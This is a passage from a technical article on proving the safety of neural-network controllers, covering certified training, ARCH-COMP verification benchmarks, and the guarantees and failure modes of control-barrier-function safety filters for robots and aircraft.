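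To reuse the box test, they treat x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ as three separate variables, which turns the polytope into part of a three-dimensional box. Before bounding the motion on a face, the program discards most combinations where the third variable does not equal the sum of the other two. On the face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the computed worst-case rate is −4/3, while the true rate is −2. The bound is loose but still negative, so the proof succeeds.

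Because the test depends only on the signs of a few numbers, it can also guide training. Harapanahalli and Coogan add a penalty to the training objective for every face on which the worst-case motion does not point inward by at least a small margin. Once all faces pass, the penalty disappears and the network trains only on its original task. The program repeats the test at each training step, so it detects when the current network has a proof.

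They first applied this to the Segway model from the 2018 filter experiments, with an uncertainty of 2% in each of 11 parameters. They trained the network to imitate a standard linear controller, which took 11.4 s after 139 s of preparing the code. FI-ODE, a method by Huang and colleagues that tests many points on the boundary of a region, took 2,758 s. However, FI-ODE certified a region with about 100 times the volume, so the faster method proved a much weaker result. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's region is larger because FI-ODE can reshape it during training, while their method keeps its region fixed.

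Their second experiment tests how the method scales. A line of vehicles shares one network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle measures its own position and speed, while the rest measure only their motion relative to their neighbours. Disturbances change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%.

| Vehicles | State variables | Setup (s) | Training (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
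| 10 | 20 | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| 16 | 32 | 128 | 170 |
| 22 | 44 | 264 | 408 |
| 28 | 56 | 478 | 1,040 |

The largest case took about 25 minutes in total. Its polytope has 168 faces, which a graphics processor evaluates in parallel. By comparison, the 2020 filter checks every corner of a box, and a box with 56 dimensions has about 7 × 10¹⁶ corners. The training objective contained only the safety penalty, so these times do not include teaching the vehicles to drive well.

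Certified training does not help a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*. They point out that the 2023 test can confirm a proposed region but gives no way to search for another if that one fails. Their method trains a second, invertible network to distort the state space so that an invariant region becomes a box. A successor to CROWN then checks whether every state in the box is still inside it at the next control update. If so, inverting the distortion gives a curved invariant region for the original system.

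Song and colleagues found such regions for all 45 of their test systems. A baseline method found none, but this is weak evidence because they had adapted it from a method that adjusts the controller during the search. The 45 successes matter more because they show that an analyst can often find a proof without retraining the network.

### Results on shared benchmarks

In ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, developers of such tools compare them on the same problems and hardware. Coogan and Harapanahalli take part with immrax, their current software, and co-wrote the reports for 2025 and 2026. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks. Four of the tools returned for the same benchmarks in 2026 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). All the benchmarks cover a limited time, mostly a few seconds, and none requires finding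 an invariant set.

The table gives times in seconds for the four cases that immrax verified without dispute. In TORA, a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring.

| Case | immrax | JuliaReach | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.12 | 0.49 | 3.18 | 2.92 |
| TORA, tanh network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 5.85 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 0.04 | 0.15 | 4.73 | 7.05 |
| Navigation, robust network | 32.64 | 7.58 | 2.27 | 22.46 |

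On the first three, immrax was the fastest by a factor of at least 2.7. On the navigation task, where a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal, immrax had to split the starting box into 225 pieces and was the slowest.

The times are not quite comparable, because immrax solves a slightly different problem. In the benchmarks, the network issues a command at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 s, and the machine holds it until the next one. immrax treats the network as reacting continuously, so its proofs may not hold for the real, delayed controller. The difference changed the outcome for a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification and immrax found that the continuous version violates it. For a rotating rigid body, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their summary of immrax's results but describe a successful proof in their text.

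The software has no listed result for seven of the 12 benchmarks. One of the seven is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. CORA verified it in 33 s, while CROWN-Reach had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each side of the box of starting states to a hundredth of its length.

Two benchmarks remain unverified as stated. In one, a cart that receives a new command every 0.02 s must balance a pole. CORA proved this only for a starting box with sides 40% of the original length and less than 3% of the original volume. In the other, a spacecraft approaching a second one must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but no tool has proved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit. There is also very little room for overestimation,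 since one corner of the starting box has a speed of 0.396 m/s against a limit of 0.403 m/s.

Verification tools have improved more in speed than in the number of problems they solve. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues noted speed-ups of up to tenfold among returning tools. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of verified cases hardly changed.

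How a network was trained can affect verification more than the choice of software does. The navigation task has two networks of the same size, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 s to verify the standard network and 2.3 s to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. This supports the idea behind certified training, though so far only on small networks, since none in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

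## What a safety filter guarantees for a learned policy

A safety filter's guarantee covers any policy, whereas a proof about a trained network covers only that network. The filter's guarantee is general because the invariance theorem concerns the input that reaches the motors, regardless of which controller proposed it. An engineer therefore does not need to know the policy's training method or objective. In the earlier example of a robot facing a wall at 10 m, with h = 10 − x and α(h) = 0.5h, a policy trained to hit the wall as hard as possible would get no closer to it than one that always commands full speed.

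The theorem requires the filtered input to be Lipschitz. Networks made of standard layers are Lipschitz, but a policy that picks its actions at random is not. This matters less on a digital controller, which holds each input constant until the next update. Safety then depends on whether the updates come often enough.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* separates a primary controller, which pursues the task, from the mechanism that enforces safety. In its opening example, the primary controller is a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain but not of the pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the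 ground.

For the same reason, engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the filter again. The Robotarium relies on this to run control code that outside users upload. Its operators treat the code as a black box, and a barrier-function program prevents the robots from colliding.

### Switching and minimal correction

Hobbs and colleagues simulate a case that shows how switching to a backup controller differs from adjusting the input. A car starts at rest 1.75 m from a wall, and its controller always demands full acceleration. Acceleration and braking are both limited to 1 m/s². An ideal switching filter lets the car accelerate for half the distance, to 1.32 m/s, and then brakes fully. A barrier filter with h = d − v²/2 and α(h) = h begins to reduce the acceleration after 0.22 m, at 0.66 m/s.

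Switching therefore restricts the policy less, but it can make the input jump back and forth at the boundary, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. A barrier filter responds smoothly, but it must compute gradients and it intervenes earlier.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee holds for the filter's model of the robot. Suppose the real robot moves toward the wall 0.3 m/s faster than commanded, and the policy keeps pushing it that way. Then dh/dt = −0.5h − 0.3, and h settles at −0.6. From x = 6, the robot would cross the wall's position after about 4.1 seconds and settle 0.6 m past it, where the filter's command to reverse at 0.3 m/s cancels the error.

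An error in the state estimate has a similar effect. If the robot overestimates its distance by 0.5 m, it ends up 0.5 m past the wall. An engineer who knows the bounds on these errors can subtract 0.3 m/s from the speed limit and 0.5 m from the measured distance.

| Error | End position without a margin | With a margin, error present | With a margin, error absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s too fast | 0.6 m past the wall | at the wall | 0.6 m short |
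| Distance 0.5 m too high | 0.5 m past | at the wall | 0.5 m short |
| Both | 1.1 m past | at the wall | 1.1 m short |

The last column covers excess caution, which can itself reduce safety if people respond by disabling the filter. The designers of the aircraft system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and counted an intervention as acceptable only if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. One pilot expected pilots to switch the system off after a single false intervention.

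Some errors have no useful bound, and a margin would not help with them. For example, a failed navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so the designers block the manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem fails.

A margin also doesn't help when h leaves out a danger. If a person stands 8 m along the robot's path, h equals 2 at that spot, and the filter allows the robot to drive through it at 1 m/s. The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that the robot never reaches the wall.

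The program must also have a solution. A valid backup controller ensures this for one safe set under the model, but separate limits can conflict. Suppose that a cart follows the robot towards the wall at 1 m/s, and that a second barrier function, the gap between them, also uses α(h) = 0.5h. To satisfy the second constraint, the robot needs a speed of at least 1 − 0.5(x − y), where y is the cart's position. Once the cart is less than 2 m from the wall, this minimum exceeds the limit of 0.5(10 − x) wherever the robot is, so no speed satisfies both constraints. Engineers then have to decide which limit to relax. One aircraft architecture deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and may let the aircraft leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

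Updates must also come often enough. The robot keeps its last permitted speed between updates, so with α(h) = 0.5h it is sure not to pass the wall only if updates come at least every 2 seconds. With an update every 3 seconds, a robot at x = 6 would travel 6 m at 2 m/s and end up 2 m past the wall. A steeper α(h) = 2h would reduce the overshoot caused by the 0.3 m/s speed error to 0.15 m, but it requires an update at least every 0.5 seconds.

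Curved boundaries add a further error. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) bounds it for robots that receive speed commands. At the update times, h can fall below zero by at most μ/(αΔt), where Δt is the update interval, α is now a constant, and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. For a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s in a circular arena of radius 10 m, with h = 100 − ‖x‖², α = 0.5 and Δt = 0.01 s, the bound allows an overshoot of about 1 mm. At this update rate, errors in the model and the state estimate matter far more.

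Finally, the system must start inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if it is outside the set and a collision is already unavoidable, another manoeuvre might do less damage than steering back towards the set.

### Staying safe without finishing the task

The theorem does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. In the wall example, a robot that never moves satisfies the barrier condition forever. A filter can also prevent a policy from reaching its goal. If a robot moves in a plane and its policy always steers straight at a target behind a long wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall and keeps the part along it. The robot slides to the point on the wall nearest the target and stays there, which control theorists call a deadlock or undesired equilibrium. A round obstacle stops this policy only if the robot approaches exactly head-on,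 because with any sideways offset the robot slides around it.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filters can also make a system circle endlessly or diverge. They tune the controller and the filter together on simulated runs, while a separate constraint ensures that the controller would be stable without the filter. In their obstacle-avoidance simulations, this method removed some deadlocks and kept the safe set invariant. It covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not extend directly to a neural network policy.

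Running away is the more serious failure because the filter itself can cause it. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can keep h at or above zero while making other parts of the state grow without bound, even though they would have stayed bounded without it. For example, suppose the lean θ of a simplified balancing cart follows dθ/dt = θ − v, where v is the cart's speed and the input sets its acceleration. The lean decreases only when v is greater than θ. Suppose also that a filter enforces a speed limit of 1, with h = 1 − v, and the cart starts at rest with θ = 1.5. An unfiltered controller can accelerate hard enough to recover, but the filter keeps v from exceeding 1, so θ is at least 1 + 0.5eᵗ, which passes 11 within three seconds. The cart stays within the speed limit throughout, and every condition of the invariance theorem is satisfied.

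Choi and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the motion that the barrier allows must be enough to stabilise the remaining states. The cart example fails this condition because the barrier blocks the speeds that would stop the fall. Their results also need other assumptions, in some cases a sufficiently steep α. An engineer could instead include the lean in the safe set, as the Segway experimenters did, but this requires knowing in advance which states can diverge.

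### Training with the filter on

A policy that learns by trial and error may damage a physical robot, so engineers sometimes run the filter during training too. The policy may then come to depend on the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using 880 simulated agents that balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Coogan was not involved in the paper, but Kerianne Hobbs, who led the run-time assurance survey, was a co-author. The team varied the learning algorithm, the type of filter and how training accounted for the filter's interventions. They trained each combination from 10 random seeds and tested every agent 100 times, with the filter on and off.

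The table gives success rates for agents trained with the PPO algorithm and a switching filter that simulates its backup controller. In half of the cases, the agent received a small penalty during training whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
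| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D agents trained without a penalty depended heavily on the filter. Nothing in their training discouraged unsafe commands, because the filter corrected them before they had any consequences. The penalty reduced this dependence in 2D and apparently prevented it in 3D, but results varied with the random seed. Without the penalty, 3D agents docked only half the time even with the filter on.

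Across all the experiments, the most reliable agents had trained without a filter and received a penalty for each violation. Training this way is acceptable in simulation but not on hardware that a violation would destroy. Among the filters, those that switch at the boundary of a precomputed safe set worked best for training. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that barrier filters, which intervene earlier, leave the agent less to explore. They also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparisons were fair.

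More recent work tries to make the policy itself safer. Yang and colleagues filtered the policy's commands during training and added a reward term that favoured commands the filter would not have to change. They then ran the policy without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but it also removes the guarantee, leaving only evidence from trials. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy also chooses how long to wait before its next command. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated quadrotor, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. The filter improved performance as well as safety in these tests, because the policy could wait longer with a safeguard in place.

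*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, a filtered policy can perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This does not contradict the results of Hamilton and colleagues, since a policy that is optimal with its filter can still be unsafe when the filter is removed.

### When the barrier or the model is learned

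So far only the policy has been a neural network, but engineers may also want to learn h, because finding it exactly often takes too much computation. The Hamilton-Jacobi method, which supplied the Segway's safe set, finds the largest possible safe set. For the braking car, full braking gives this set, since nothing stops the car sooner. A backup controller that braked at half strength would give h = d − v² and a smaller safe set.

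*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods according to the number of state variables and the available model. With few variables and an explicit model, the numerical Hamilton-Jacobi method comes closest to the largest safe set. Barrier functions derived by hand take almost no computation, but input limits make them harder to design. The paper favours learned functions for systems with many variables, and recommends reachability functions learned by reinforcement learning where engineers can only run the system as a black box.

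A learned h, like the Segway's fitted polynomial, makes the guarantee conditional, because training checks the barrier inequality only at samples. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, therefore calls such functions barrier candidates. His networks learn only a nonnegative correction, which the program subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacles. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a represented obstacle, however inaccurate the network is. The network can still misjudge braking distance. At 1.5 m/s the car needs 1.125 m to stop, but if the network predicts 0.5 m, the filter will treat a car 1 m from the wall as safe. In tests on ground and aerial robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than hand-designed ones.

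A filter with a learned model may also run without having any effect, so a lack of interventions is not evidence that a policy is safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a filter on six simulated tasks. The filter was effective on the four that involved balancing a pole or flying a quadrotor, and h became or stayed positive during training. On the other two, from the Gymnasium collection, the model's error margin was large, and the filter's constraints were trivially satisfied, so they had no effect.

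Coogan has worked on both learned barriers and learned models. In 2020, he, Srinivasan, Dabholkar and Vela published a method that uses supervised learning to construct barrier functions from sensor data. He has since worked with Cao, and in some papers also Bloch, on systems whose dynamics are partly unknown. Coogan lists papers from 2021 and 2022 that estimate reachable and invariant sets using Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. A 2024 paper with Cao applies run-time assurance to systems that follow a planned path under partly unknown dynamics.

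A guarantee based on statistical estimates is probabilistic. Suppose the data show with 95% confidence that the robot's speed error stays within 0.3 m/s everywhere. A filter with a margin for that error then keeps the robot short of the wall with at least 95% confidence, if its other assumptions hold. By comparison, commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The 95% figure also depends on the statistical model's assumptions, such as how smoothly the unknown dynamics vary.

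In a design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a neural network serves as the backup controller, but it only proposes escape paths. A monitor simulates each path and accepts it if it stays within the limits and ends in a region already proved safe. If a new proposal fails, the machine follows the last accepted path. Safety then depends on the simulation model, not on the network, and a bad network only makes the filter more restrictive.

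Learned barriers are also part of an assisted driving project at Georgia Tech. Tsiotras, Coogan and Gombolay plan to combine neural barrier functions with reachability analysis of networks and training of safe controllers, and to test the result on AutoRally vehicles. Their poster, *Learning-Enabled Assistive Driving (LEAD)*, contains no measurements. They identify a mismatch between the goals of the learning system and those of the human driver as a source of unsafe interactions. A filter can address this only where the mismatch leads to a state that h excludes. For example, it could stop the car from leaving the road, but not from taking an exit the driver did not want.
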